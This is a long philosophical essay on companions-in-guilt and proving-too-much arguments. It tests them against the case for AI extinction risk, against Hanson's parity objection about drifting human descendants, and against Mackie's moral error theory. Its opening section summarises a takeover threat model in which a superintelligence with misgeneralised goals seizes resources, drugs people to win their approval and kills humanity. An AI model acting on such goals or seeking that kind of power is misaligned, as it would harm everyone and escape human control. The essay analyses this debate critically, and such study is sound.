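# Companions-in-guilt reasoning and whether the argument for AI risk proves too much about human descendants

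## The argument that AI values endanger the future, and the reply that it fits our descendants too

A companions-in-guilt argument defends one thing against an objection by pointing out that the same objection would discredit something else. The phrase comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who used it of other subjects that share whatever feature critics object to in morality. If the feature discredits moral judgements, it discredits those subjects too, and few critics want to go that far. The debate over artificial intelligence contains a similar argument. Many people fear that advanced AI systems will have values unlike ours and will therefore kill us, or leave a future not worth having. The economist Robin Hanson and others reply that our own descendants will also have values unlike ours, so the same reasoning condemns them. In this reply, human descendants are the AIs' companions in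 guilt. How good the reply is depends on the individual steps of the argument about AI.

### The argument in three premises

Its best-known current statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, respectively co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their subject is artificial superintelligence, a system that would outdo every human at almost every mental task. If anyone builds one with methods like today's, they hold, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a shorter statement of the same case, puts the likelihood of extinction upward of 90 percent unless governments step in soon. The core of the argument is this:

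1. Training does not fix what a mind will want in new conditions.
2. Most of the things it could want leave no room for us.
3. It will be powerful enough to get its way.

"Want" implies no feeling here. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, quotes the authors' example of the chess program Stockfish. It defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning, and that is all they mean when they describe it as wanting to win. They expect training to produce wants in this thin sense, because a system that succeeds at long and difficult tasks has to keep steering towards the result whatever gets in the way. (Not everyone grants even this much. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems must pursue goals so single-mindedly.)

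The first premise rests on how developers make AI models. They start with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to make the right output more likely. Developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likens this process to giving a plant soil, water and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. The procedure rewards good behaviour in training, but various inner drives could produce that behaviour.

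Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution. Our ancestors survived better if they sought out energy-rich food, but they passed on a taste for sugar rather than for energy itself. The two went together until people could manufacture sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. Soares made the same point with Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking in October 2025, saying that technology had turned a small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what kept them healthy into a large one. Similarly, an AI that had learned to win people's approval might discover, once it had the means, that the surest way to get people to express happiness is to drug them.

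How far the analogy holds is open to dispute. Kraus objects that AI developers can pause training to run tests and make corrections, whereas no engineer did this with evolution. The strength of the claim the analogy is meant to support also matters. It is hard to deny that training sometimes misses its target, but Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson's review of their book, quotes them as calling the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

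The first premise, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will want, isn't enough to show that we should expect the worst. The second premise gives the reason, and MIRI illustrates it with a lottery ticket, which must either win or lose but doesn't have even odds. Whatever an AI's goal may be, it will probably achieve more of it with more matter, energy and control, and people depend on air, sunlight, water and food that an AI could put to other uses. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a motive to get rid of them. Even an AI with nothing to fear from us could make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat of its machinery. An AI could do all this without malice, just as humans have nothing against orangutans but clear their forests for the land.

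MIRI argues that we can't rely on being useful enough to an AI to be worth keeping. Economists' principle of comparative advantage holds that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this fails once the stronger party has more to gain by taking over than by trading, and gives the example of horses, whose usefulness did not protect them after the car arrived. In their online *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that, for almost any problem, humans are not the most efficient solution. On this argument, we can predict roughly what the AI will do about us without knowing what it will want.

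As for power, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of work every week, though MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI models could monitor the dangerous one, laboratories could tighten their security, and by then there might be billions of other capable AI agents with an interest in stopping any single one from taking over. These are serious doubts about the third premise, but they matter little here because Hanson objects to a different part of the argument and is willing to assume that our successors will be far more powerful than we are.

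### Two conclusions, and the fragility of value

The three premises imply that AIs will kill living people (the lethal conclusion). Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that the future that AIs make will contain little of worth (the value conclusion). The two are easy to confuse because a dead planet would confirm both.

The second strand is older. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human "morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. According to Yudkowsky's thesis, called the fragility of value, a future shaped by values slightly different from ours would lose nearly all its worth.

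Yudkowsky supports the argument by imagining minds that each lack one part of human value. A mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, the human dislike of repeating the same thing, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that had boredom but didn't care whether its feelings corresponded to anything real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. If a mind didn't value experience itself, there could be real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be ruinous, but not that every one would be.

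Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence without boredom would not see endless repetition as a mistake, however intelligent it was, because by its standards repetition isn't one. Boredom's usefulness is also no reason to expect it in every clever mind. A mind with a fixed goal has reason to explore only while exploring helps it achieve that goal, after which it does best to keep using the best option it has found. The desire for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved.

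These examples support a slightly weaker claim than the thesis. Each removes a component of value entirely, and Grace doubts that they show much about small errors in all the components at once. Still, with the thesis, the value conclusion can be reached without the second premise. If training leaves an AI with values somewhat different from ours, and carrying out such values produces almost nothing of worth, then an AI that gets its way will make the future nearly worthless, whether or not it has any motive to kill anyone.

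In the 2025 book, the second strand becomes a claim about rarity. In Hanson's paraphrase, states of mind that are joyful, or that embody value in any way, are so uncommon among the possibilities that no given process of selection or training is likely to produce them. The book compares human happiness to a taste for homes containing a large prime number of stones. It argues that most AIs would not choose a future full of happy, free people, just as most alien species would not choose to live in such homes. Rarity is a separate claim from fragility, since good futures could be a small part of all possible futures and still survive modest changes in the values that shape them.

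Some people accept one conclusion without the other. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, given that humanity itself succeeded earlier forms of life. Sutton entertains the conclusion that AI would kill us but dismisses the one about value. The reverse is also possible, since an AI might leave everyone now alive in peace but fill the rest of the galaxy with something that nobody would ever enjoy.

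Yudkowsky and Soares accept both conclusions, but they count the extinction of humanity as a separate harm, a tragedy even if something splendid came after. They also deny that they are judging the future by twenty-first-century tastes, and they call a civilisation locked for ever into present-day values "outright dystopian". They use "valuable" in a broad, cosmopolitan sense that has room for alien civilisations people today could hardly understand. They object that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan and would leave no room for anyone else. In a parable by Soares, an AI burns every living thing for fuel and uses the energy to fill galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that never repeat and have no audience.

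### Value drift and the parity objection

So they want values to keep changing, which means they need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The bad kind is usually called value drift, meaning change over time in what people or other agents value that doesn't come from reflection they would endorse.

Most ancient societies practised slavery, and Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, defended it as natural. Today hardly anyone does. Whether this change was drift depends on whether the ancients would have come to share our view if they had thought the matter through, so comparing their attitudes with ours cannot settle it. The game designer Frank Lantz takes up the question in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, his paraphrase of a series of recorded conversations between Hanson and others. In it, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse the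 change, which would mean it was not drift. Hanson responds with a list of changes he thinks they would have deplored: people no longer worship the old gods, honour their family lineage or treat their elders with respect, and they care more about romance and less about devotion to family. If he is right, these changes were drift, even though many people today welcome them.

The parity objection starts from what our descendants share with AIs. They too will get their values from selection and training (much of it by culture), live in conditions nobody can foresee, and be far more powerful than we are. If that is enough to show that AIs will be lethal and their future worthless, Hanson contends, it shows the same of any descendants who change, and hardly anyone is willing to believe that.

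A parity objection is the claim that an argument against one thing applies equally to another thing we are unwilling to condemn. Such an argument is said to prove too much, because its reasoning, if it worked, would also establish something false or unacceptable. Suppose a neighbour wants the council to close a playground because a child broke an arm there. Children break arms at school too, so by the same reasoning the council should close the schools. We can tell that this reasoning is flawed even before we work out what is wrong with it.

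The classic case is Anselm of Canterbury's argument for the existence of God in his *Proslogion* of 1078. Anselm defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. Even a fool who denies that God exists understands this definition, he reasoned, so the being exists at least in the fool's understanding. But existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could conceive of a greater one, the same being existing in reality, which would contradict the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality too.

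Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, objected to Anselm's proof of God's existence in *In Behalf of the Fool*, and both his objection and Anselm's answer survive. Gaunilo imagined hearing about a lost island richer and more excellent than any other land. He understands the description, so the island exists in his understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so the island must be somewhere in the ocean. Gaunilo wrote that if a man offered him this as a serious proof, he would not know which of them was the greater fool. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks 2005) reduces the objection to a short argument. If Anselm's proof were sound, we could give a sound proof that a greatest conceivable island exists. We cannot, so Anselm's proof is not sound.

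Gaunilo's island parody does not show which of Anselm's steps is false. Gaunilo thought one should show that the excellent thing exists before drawing inferences from its excellence, but his objection does not depend on that view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, the method is attractive because a critic who cannot fault the logic, or convince the other side that a premise is false, still has an adequate objection if the parody succeeds.

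Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to the being than which nobody can conceive a greater, and that if anyone could make it apply to something else, he would find the lost island and give it to him. The modern philosopher Alvin Plantinga has suggested a possible difference. Knowledge has a maximum, which is to know everything, but any island would be better with a few more palm trees, so the idea of a greatest conceivable island makes no sense. The *Encyclopedia* entry points out that palm trees eventually crowd each other, so adding more does not always improve an island. Besides, the proof is just as absurd if we replace the island with the highest possible score on a test, which certainly has a maximum. Islands differ from God in many ways, but Anselm needs a difference that rescues one of his premises.

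Someone who accepts the argument about AI can give Anselm's kind of reply, that AIs differ from human descendants in a way that matters. Or they can accept the conclusion about descendants too, and agree that people whose values drift far enough would also leave a future that is lethal or worthless by our standards. Or they can admit that the argument is too sweeping, and replace the premise that also applies to our descendants with a more specific one about AI.

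## How an argument can be faulted for proving too much, and the three ways to answer

These replies address different parts of the parity objection. To state it in full, let A be the thing someone argues against and B the thing a critic compares with it.

1. If the argument works against A, it works equally well against B.
2. B does not deserve that verdict.
3. So the argument does not work against A.

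Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) has a short example. Somebody tells an atheist that atheism is a mistake because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The atheist answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, yet we may disbelieve in Bigfoot. Here A is disbelief in God, and B is disbelief in Bigfoot.

### The two claims and the three replies

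The objection needs two claims. The companionship claim is that the argument carries over to the second case, and the costliness claim is that the result there is bad enough to count against the argument. The philosophers Cowie and Rowland use these names in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on companions in guilt.

Their example is an argument that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality so widely and persistently. But people also disagree about the age of the Earth. The best estimates are about 4.5 billion years, young-Earth creationists say about 6,000, and the dispute shows little sign of ending. The companionship claim is that the two disagreements are of the same kind. The costliness claim is that it would be absurd to conclude that the Earth has no particular age. The Earth's age is a good choice of companion because creationists and geologists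 both think the Earth has one, for reasons unrelated to morality.

The companionship claim requires more than a loose resemblance between the two cases. Alignment Forum's *proving too much*, a short definition on a website for AI safety research, requires that the argument extend to false things as easily or naturally as to true ones. If the critic has to alter the argument to fit the second case, the fault may lie in the critic's changes.

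Two of the three possible answers let the believer in the Bigfoot example keep the original argument unchanged. The believer could deny the companionship claim by saying that a large ape living in the woods would leave bones and droppings, whereas a creator of the universe need not, so our failure to find any trace counts only against Bigfoot. Or they could deny the costliness claim by agreeing that we should keep an open mind about Bigfoot.

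Or the believer could narrow the claim that we may never disbelieve what we can't disprove, so that it covers only things many people report having encountered. The believer would then have conceded the objection and changed the argument, and would have to defend the new version from the beginning. The new version may also prove too much, since many people report having encountered Bigfoot.

In the AI debate, people who think AIs differ from human descendants in a way that matters deny the companionship claim. People who accept that descendants with drifted values would leave a worthless future deny the costliness claim. People who narrow the argument deny neither claim, so they concede that their original argument fails.

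An argument can prove too much by leading to advice that nobody could follow, even if it implies no plain falsehood. Critics often say that Pascal's Wager proves too much. The Wager is the argument that we should believe in God because believers stand to gain eternal salvation and unbelievers risk eternal damnation. As Mizrahi explains in *On Proving Too Much*, the same reasoning recommends belief in any rival god who offers similar rewards and punishments, and nobody can consistently believe in all of them.

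Some implications are also harder to accept than others. If the argument about AI implied that our descendants will exterminate everyone who stands in their way, most people would conclude that the argument had gone wrong. A fair number could believe, however unwelcome the thought, that people a million years from now will care about nothing we would recognise as valuable. The objection may therefore succeed against the argument for the lethal conclusion but fail against the argument for the value conclusion, or the reverse if the companionship claim is weaker in the lethal case.

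### Companions by entailment and companions by analogy

How hard it is to deny the companionship claim depends on how the two cases are connected. Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, distinguishes two kinds of connection. In companionship by analogy, the two subjects share the feature that critics find objectionable. In companionship by entailment, claims about one subject imply claims about the other. If colours and moral values both depended on how people respond to the world, they would be companions by analogy, but the fact that grass is green would still imply nothing about right and wrong. If the claim that a creature has a mind implied that some things are good or bad, nobody could consistently accept that there are minds and deny that there are values. Companions by entailment are always companions by analogy, but the reverse does not hold.

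Lillehammer uses an imaginary animal, the gird, to show how an analogy can fail. Girds are silvery birds with gills that weigh 500 grams on average. Suppose you doubt that girds exist, and I try to persuade you by comparing them with things you do believe in. I might point out that some vegetables weigh 500 grams, but the weight is accidental. I might point out that many fish are silvery, but you never doubted girds because of their colour. Or I might point out that fish have gills. This comparison concerns the feature that bothered you, but it still doesn't help, because gills are unremarkable in an animal that lives in water and very odd in one that spends its life in the air.

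The most important answer for the argument about AI is that a shared feature can be harmful in one case and not in the other. It may be true that nobody can predict the values of future AIs or of future people, but this unpredictability could be dangerous only in beings who don't grow up among other people. A critic who argues by analogy has to show that the shared feature does the same harm in both cases.

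An otherwise sound parallel can also fail because one case has a feature that the other lacks. The philosopher Renford Bambrough defended morality by comparing it with logic, arguing in part that reasoning has to stop somewhere in both. Lillehammer replies that logic might still be more secure, perhaps because we cannot think at all without it. He grants, however, that each additional parallel helps, because a sceptic can no longer hold a suspicious feature against morality in particular once logic turns out to share it. Similarly, each feature that AIs share with our descendants leaves one fewer reason for singling out AIs, though no list of similarities can rule out a difference that nobody has listed.

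A general premise removes this weakness, as an example from Aristotle shows. Someone argues that it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans, because the Thebans' war against the Phocians was an evil for Thebes. As a bare comparison this is weak, since Athens differs from Thebes in many ways. But Aristotle linked the two cases with a general proposition, that it is an evil to fight one's neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that this proposition can be read as a hidden premise, which makes the argument a deduction. If fighting neighbours is an evil and Thebes is Athens's neighbour, then it would be an evil for Athens to fight Thebes, however else the two cities differ.

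The premise that a future will be nearly worthless if powerful agents whose values differ from ours shape it doesn't mention machines. If our descendants will be powerful and have different values, the premise implies that their future will be nearly worthless, just as it does for AIs. Lillehammer's entailments run directly from one subject to the other, whereas here both conclusions follow from one premise, but in both cases the critic no longer has to show that the two subjects are alike in other respects. Someone who holds this premise therefore cannot avoid the conclusion about our descendants by pointing out that they will have bodies or love their children.

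Defenders of the argument for AI risk can still question whether its premise covers our descendants. Yudkowsky's fragility thesis makes an exception for goals that derive closely enough from human morals. Whether our distant descendants' goals will do so is an empirical question, and someone who expects them to do so can keep the thesis and reject the companionship claim.

### What a successful objection leaves unknown

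If the companionship and costliness claims are both true, then something is wrong with the argument but, as with Gaunilo's island, we don't yet know what. Cowie and Rowland point out that we also don't know what the right view of the subject is.

Mizrahi distinguishes three things people can mean when they say that an argument proves too much. If the argument is valid, a false result in the parallel case shows that at least one premise is false. If we are sure of the premises, it shows that the argument is invalid. If the argument offers good reasons for its conclusion rather than a proof, the parallel case shows that those reasons do not settle the matter.

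This last and mildest version fits much of the argument about AI, because some of the argument's premises are about what is likely. One premise is that most of the things a mind could want leave no room for us. This gives some reason to expect trouble, but it need not justify an estimate as high as MIRI's. A person could accept the parity objection in this sense, lower their estimate, and still think the danger serious.

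It also matters which premise is false. If slightly different values need not ruin a future, we have less to fear from an AI whose values are slightly wrong, but one whose values are wildly wrong could be just as bad. If training constrains a mind's aims more than we thought, even an AI with wildly wrong values becomes less likely.

An argument that proves too much can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a friend says that the mushroom in your hand is poisonous because it is white. That argument proves too much, since it would also make white button mushrooms poisonous, and they are good to eat. But this objection doesn't show that your mushroom is safe, because some white mushrooms are deadly.

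Richard Joyce makes the same complaint about companions-in-guilt arguments in ethics. According to a review of Cowie and Rowland's collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks they confuse a position with one argument for it. His example is moral error theory, the view that moral judgements claim to state facts and that there are no such facts. The reviewer agrees in principle but replies that nearly all error theorists rely on some form of the argument under attack, so their position would lose much of its support if that argument failed. Atheism is different, because atheists have more arguments for their position.

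So we also need to know how much of the fear of AI rests on reasoning that applies to our descendants. The objection could undermine much of a person's case for fearing AI if they fear it only because its values will differ from ours, but much less if their fear comes mainly from what they have seen AI systems do.

### When one person's refutation is another person's proof

There is an awkward feature of the objection that has nothing to do with AI. Logicians call the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" *modus ponens*. The step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" is *modus tollens*. Cowie and Rowland consider the claim that if we have no moral knowledge, then we have no mathematical knowledge either. Most people are sure that we have mathematical knowledge, and so they conclude by modus tollens that scepticism about morality is mistaken. But a convinced sceptic about morality can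 accept the same conditional and conclude by modus ponens that, surprisingly, we have no mathematical knowledge. (Cowie and Rowland attach the two Latin names the other way round.)

People who disagree about AI can likewise agree that if the general premise is true, descendants with different values will leave a nearly worthless future. A critic who finds that conclusion incredible will reject the premise, while someone who finds the premise convincing will accept the conclusion, and neither makes a mistake in logic. Such objections therefore do little to move people who have already given up the companion, as *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* argues about ethics.

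Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, calls this deadlock the bane of philosophy. He worries about an onlooker who has no opinion yet and wants to know which side to believe. She can't use logic to decide, because "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", so each side can restate its reasoning in the form the other side uses.

Williamson considers several other things that might help and finds that none do. Intuitions differ, and someone who doubts a conclusion has good reason to suspect even an innocent-looking premise that leads to it. The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. At most one side can have only true premises, but they are arguing about which side that is.

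Even a mathematical proof usually supports only the "if ... then" part of an argument. For example, a rigorous version of the physicist Richard Cox's theorem shows that if our degrees of belief meet certain conditions, they must behave like probabilities. People who think rational degrees of belief need not behave like probabilities accept the proof but reject one of the conditions.

Williamson thinks that two things can break a deadlock in some cases. The first is an appeal to what he calls normal informal standards of what is reasonable, which are norms that people widely follow. One such norm is that if you know only that a coin is fair, you should be as confident of heads as of tails. When these standards support only one side's premise, the other side must give a further argument.

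Williamson applies this to the sceptic who says that you don't know you aren't a brain in a vat, so you don't know that the thing in front of you is your hand. The common-sense reply is that you do know it is your hand, so you know you aren't a brain in a vat. By ordinary standards it would be unreasonable to deny that you know your own hand when you hold it up, but no ordinary standard requires us to believe the sceptic's premise. Williamson concludes that the sceptic has more arguing to do, though he does not say that this refutes the sceptic. He suggests using questionnaires to find out what people's standards are.

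The second remedy, argument by interpretation, is to replace a vague idea with an exact definition that is clearly the best available. For example, one might define a person's degree of belief in something as the odds at which they would think a bet on it fair, whichever side they had to take. A bookmaker can then guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Anyone who still denies that rational degrees of belief obey those laws has to find fault with the definition or offer a better one.

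Williamson admits that someone could reverse the reasoning behind his own solution. If ordinary standards have authority, then some deadlocks have a solution. Someone who is certain that no deadlock has a solution could therefore conclude that ordinary standards have no authority. So he presents his account as an explanation of how deadlocks can end, and doesn't expect it to persuade a determined opponent.

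His account gives a mixed result for the argument about AI. Most people would think it unreasonable to deny that their great-grandchildren could have lives worth living, even if their values would shock us. No ordinary standard supports the premise that a small difference in values makes a future nearly worthless. So for near descendants, the defender of the general premise needs to give a further argument.

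Ordinary standards give little guidance about people a million years from now. Williamson allows that such standards may be reliable only in typical circumstances, and nobody has experience of circumstances like these. Defining "our values" might help more. One person may use the term to mean what we enjoy and admire today, and another to mean whatever we would come to admire after long reflection. If so, they could both be right about the distant future while appearing to contradict each other.

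### The deadlock in numbers

Few people are completely certain of either the general premise or its denial, and the deadlock is easier to measure once we allow for degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents a theorem that Patrick Suppes first proved in 1966. In every valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (one minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

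Let G be the general premise and D the conclusion about descendants. The parity objection argues from "if G then D" and "not D" to "not G". The uncertainty of "not G" is just the probability of G, and the uncertainty of "not D" is the probability of D. The theorem therefore gives

P(G) ≤ P(D) + 1 − P(if G then D).

If G is true, D is either true or false. The probability that G and D are both true can't exceed P(D). G is true and D is false exactly when "if G then D" is false, which has probability 1 − P(if G then D).

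Suppose, for illustration, that you give D a probability of 0.10 because you think it very unlikely that our descendants will leave a worthless future. If you give the conditional a probability of 0.95, you can give G at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If you are less sure that the argument carries over and give the conditional only 0.60, the limit rises to 0.50. So even if the result is absurd, the objection is only as strong as the companionship claim.

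The same inequality works in the other direction. Someone who gives G a probability of 0.80 and the conditional 0.95 must give D at least 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. If they also hold D at 0.10, their opinions are inconsistent and at least one has to change. They could lower G to 0.15, as the critic recommends. They could raise D to 0.75 and accept the conclusion about descendants. Or they could lower the conditional to 0.30 and deny that the argument carries over. The inequality shows how large each change would have to be, but not which one to make.

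Logicians count "if G then D" as true whenever G is false, so a probability of 0.60 for the conditional is not the same as a 60 percent chance of D if G is true. If 0.60 is meant in the second sense, the limit on the probability of G is much tighter. The probability of D must then be at least 0.60 times that of G, so a person who gives D 0.10 can give G no more than about 0.17. To give G as much as 0.50, they would have to think that D is at most 20 percent likely even if G is true.

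### Which differences count

Anyone who denies the companionship claim has to name a difference between the two cases. Differences are easy to find, but one is relevant only if it is real, it bears on the premise the argument depends on, and it was not invented just to deny the claim.

Whether a difference is real is a factual question. For example, the claim that human values change slowly enough for each generation to correct the last may or may not fit the historical record. A difference that people merely hope for, or that held in the past but may not hold in future, gives an argument little support.

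Woods and Hudak (1989) argue in *By Parity of Reasoning* that someone who argues by parity claims that two arguments have the same underlying structure, and so must both succeed or both fail. On their account, a difference between the two cases matters only if it affects whether the argument is valid.

In one example, a father gives pocket money to his son Bobby, and a neighbour reasons that he should give some to his other son, Billy, too. The neighbour assumes that other things are equal between the boys. If Billy has been naughty, they are not equal, and the father may have a good reason to give him nothing. A mere difference in hair colour would not affect the reasoning. The philosopher Mary Hesse similarly required that the two cases in a scientific analogy not differ in the essential properties and causes at work in the first. The fact that AIs run on chips and people on brains matters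 only if it changes how values form, or what a future shaped by those values is worth.

English law has a good example of a distinction that is not ad hoc. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman had fallen ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords held the manufacturer liable because carelessness in making such a product could foreseeably cause harm and the consumer had no chance to examine it first. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the court did not apply it, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about its defects. The judges relied on a difference that the principle already mentioned. If they had instead limited the principle to drinks, the distinction would have been ad hoc, because there was no reason to draw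 it except to excuse the crane's maker.

People may look for a difference only after an objection prompts them to, so noticing it late does not always make it an excuse. The test is whether there is a reason to think the difference matters, other than wanting to escape the objection.

Often the original argument never mentioned the difference, as in Woods and Hudak's main example, a well-known argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up in hospital to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. You might have to stay in bed for nine months, for nine years, or for the rest of your life. Thomson argues that you may disconnect yourself, and that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy that results from rape. Woods and Hudak object that pregnancy has a known length and does not generally confine a woman to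 bed. Even if they are right, these differences matter only if your freedom to disconnect yourself depends on how long and how completely you are confined. If it does, the argument about the violinist is missing a premise about confinement, which we should add.

The same applies to AI. Suppose someone defends the general premise by saying that our descendants will be conscious and that AIs may not be. If this is true, it could well affect what a future is worth, but the premise was only about values. To use the difference, the defender has to revise the premise, perhaps to say that a future shaped by agents with different values is nearly worthless unless those agents are conscious. The defender now also needs evidence that AIs will not be conscious, and has given up the claim that different values are enough to ruin a future. The defender meant to deny the companionship claim but has narrowed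 the argument instead. A difference can save the original argument only if the premises already included it, as they included the chance to examine the product in the ginger beer case.

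## What the companions-in-guilt debate about morality has shown

Philosophers have long tested all three replies in the dispute that gave companions in guilt their name. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie defended moral error theory, which denies that there are moral facts. Cowie and Rowland quote him as writing that his opponents' best move was "to look for companions in guilt". Mackie's opponents have tried several companions, and in recent years they have mostly settled on our reasons for believing things.

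### Mackie's argument from queerness

If you saw a stranger being gratuitously cruel, you would judge that he ought to stop, and you wouldn't take this back on learning that he enjoys cruelty or that local custom permits it. You would think he has a reason to stop, whatever he wants and whatever his neighbours accept. Philosophers call such a reason categorical. Many everyday reasons are not categorical. Your reason to go for a beer after work disappears if you don't want one, and a rule of etiquette gives you a reason only where people observe it.

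Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, divides the error theorist's argument into a claim about what moral judgements presuppose and a claim about what exists:

1. If anything is morally right or wrong, there are categorical reasons.
2. There are no categorical reasons.
3. So nothing is morally right or wrong.

The moral realists (people who believe in moral facts) who use the companions strategy accept the first premise, so the dispute is about the second. Mackie argued for it by saying that a categorical reason would be a very queer thing, unlike anything else in the universe. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, quotes a later version from Richard Garner, who found it "hard to make sense of a demand without a demander". Legislators make the demands of the law and polite society makes those of etiquette, but nobody in particular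 demands that the stranger stop.

In the 1980s and 1990s, colour was a popular companion. A thing's colour depends partly on how creatures like us see, but thinking a rose is blue doesn't make it blue. The philosopher John McDowell argued that values could likewise depend on our sensibility and still leave room for mistakes. Critics, notably Simon Blackburn and Crispin Wright, found the comparison strained. One obvious problem is that a rose's colour doesn't require anybody to do anything, so it lacks the feature that Mackie found queer. Colour may help against someone who objects that values depend on us, but to answer Mackie, realists needed a companion that, like morality, includes requirements on how we act.

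### The epistemic version, premise by premise

Epistemic reasons are reasons to believe something, such as evidence for it, rather than reasons to act. They too seem to apply to you whatever you want. Wittwer points out that the statistics on human lifespans give you a reason to believe you will die before your 120th birthday, even if you desperately want to live longer.

Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, quotes a compact version of the argument that Rowland, who also publishes as Cosker-Rowland, gave in 2013. Slightly shortened, it runs:

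1. According to the moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no reasons for belief.
3. There are reasons for belief.
4. So there are categorical reasons.
5. So the error theory is false.

The second premise, the companionship claim, is true if reasons for belief are categorical by nature, meaning that nothing that depended on your wishes could be a reason for belief. The third premise supplies the costliness claim, and realists have defended it in several ways.

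Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that people who deny that there are epistemic reasons contradict themselves if they claim to have a reason to believe their denial. If they say they have none, then nobody has a reason to believe anything else, and no belief is better justified than any other. Cuneo adds that there would be no arguments, since to argue is to offer premises as evidence for a conclusion. He doubts that Mackie, who relied on argument, would have been willing to accept such consequences. Rowland defends epistemic reasons by appealing to knowledge. You know something only if you are justified in believing it, so without reasons for belief nobody would know anything, not even that a thought is now occurring.

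The last step of Rowland's argument claims a little too much. The argument refutes a theory that denies all categorical reasons, but someone could still deny only the moral ones. They would need a new ground, because they could no longer argue that categorical reasons are too queer to exist. Cowie's formulation of the argument draws the safer conclusion that the arguments for moral error theory don't establish it.

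### Cowie's dilemma

In the 2014 paper, Cowie grants realists that reasons for belief have every feature that has made people suspicious of morality, and that it would be wrong to deny that such reasons exist. He still thinks the argument cannot work, because of a problem that arises when realists try to defend the premise that there are reasons for belief.

Suppose defenders of the companions-in-guilt argument say that denying epistemic reasons is self-defeating. This gives us grounds to believe in epistemic reasons but not in moral ones, because someone can deny that anything is morally wrong and still have excellent evidence for the denial. Reasons for belief therefore have what Cowie calls a special property. We must accept them even though they are categorical, but categorical reasons in general remain as suspect as before. Moral reasons lack the special property, so we may still reject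 them. Cowie calls this the objection from disparity.

Suppose instead that the realists don't appeal to special properties. They might say it is simply incredible that no belief has more merit than another. But they could equally say it is incredible that there is nothing wrong with torturing babies for fun. If this kind of appeal works, it refutes moral error theory directly, and the argument doesn't need to bring in reasons for belief (the objection from redundancy). On Cowie's view, the companions argument is therefore either unsound or redundant.

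The charge of redundancy is the easier one to answer. An error theorist is unlikely to be moved by the example about torture, because she gave up such claims when she adopted the theory. But she may never have considered giving up reasons for belief. Cowie and Rowland see it as a strength of the strategy that it can appeal to a drawback the opponent recognises independently of her views on morality. Lillehammer adds that even a strictly unnecessary parallel can inform those of us who fall short of "philosophical omniscience".

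Disparity is more serious. According to Wittwer, both Ramon Das and Rowland replied that Cowie had misdescribed the companionship claim, which requires only that the two subjects share the suspect feature, not that we have the same grounds for believing in both. This must be right as far as it goes, because a companion is useful only if we are surer of it than of the thing we are defending. Lillehammer makes this part of his definition of such arguments. If that difference in confidence were enough to defeat the argument, no companions argument could succeed.

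But Cowie could still say that the special property makes an exception only for reasons for belief. Whether he is entitled to this depends on what kind of premise the error theorist began with. Zhou and Borchert illustrate this with a story in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023). Alice doesn't believe in ghosts or ghouls, because she thinks both are spooky and spooky things do not exist. Later, the best scientific theories turn out to require ghosts, and she reluctantly accepts that ghosts exist. Asked about ghouls, she repeats that spooky things do not exist. This is no longer reasonable, because she gave up that principle when she accepted ghosts, though she may have other grounds for doubting ghouls.

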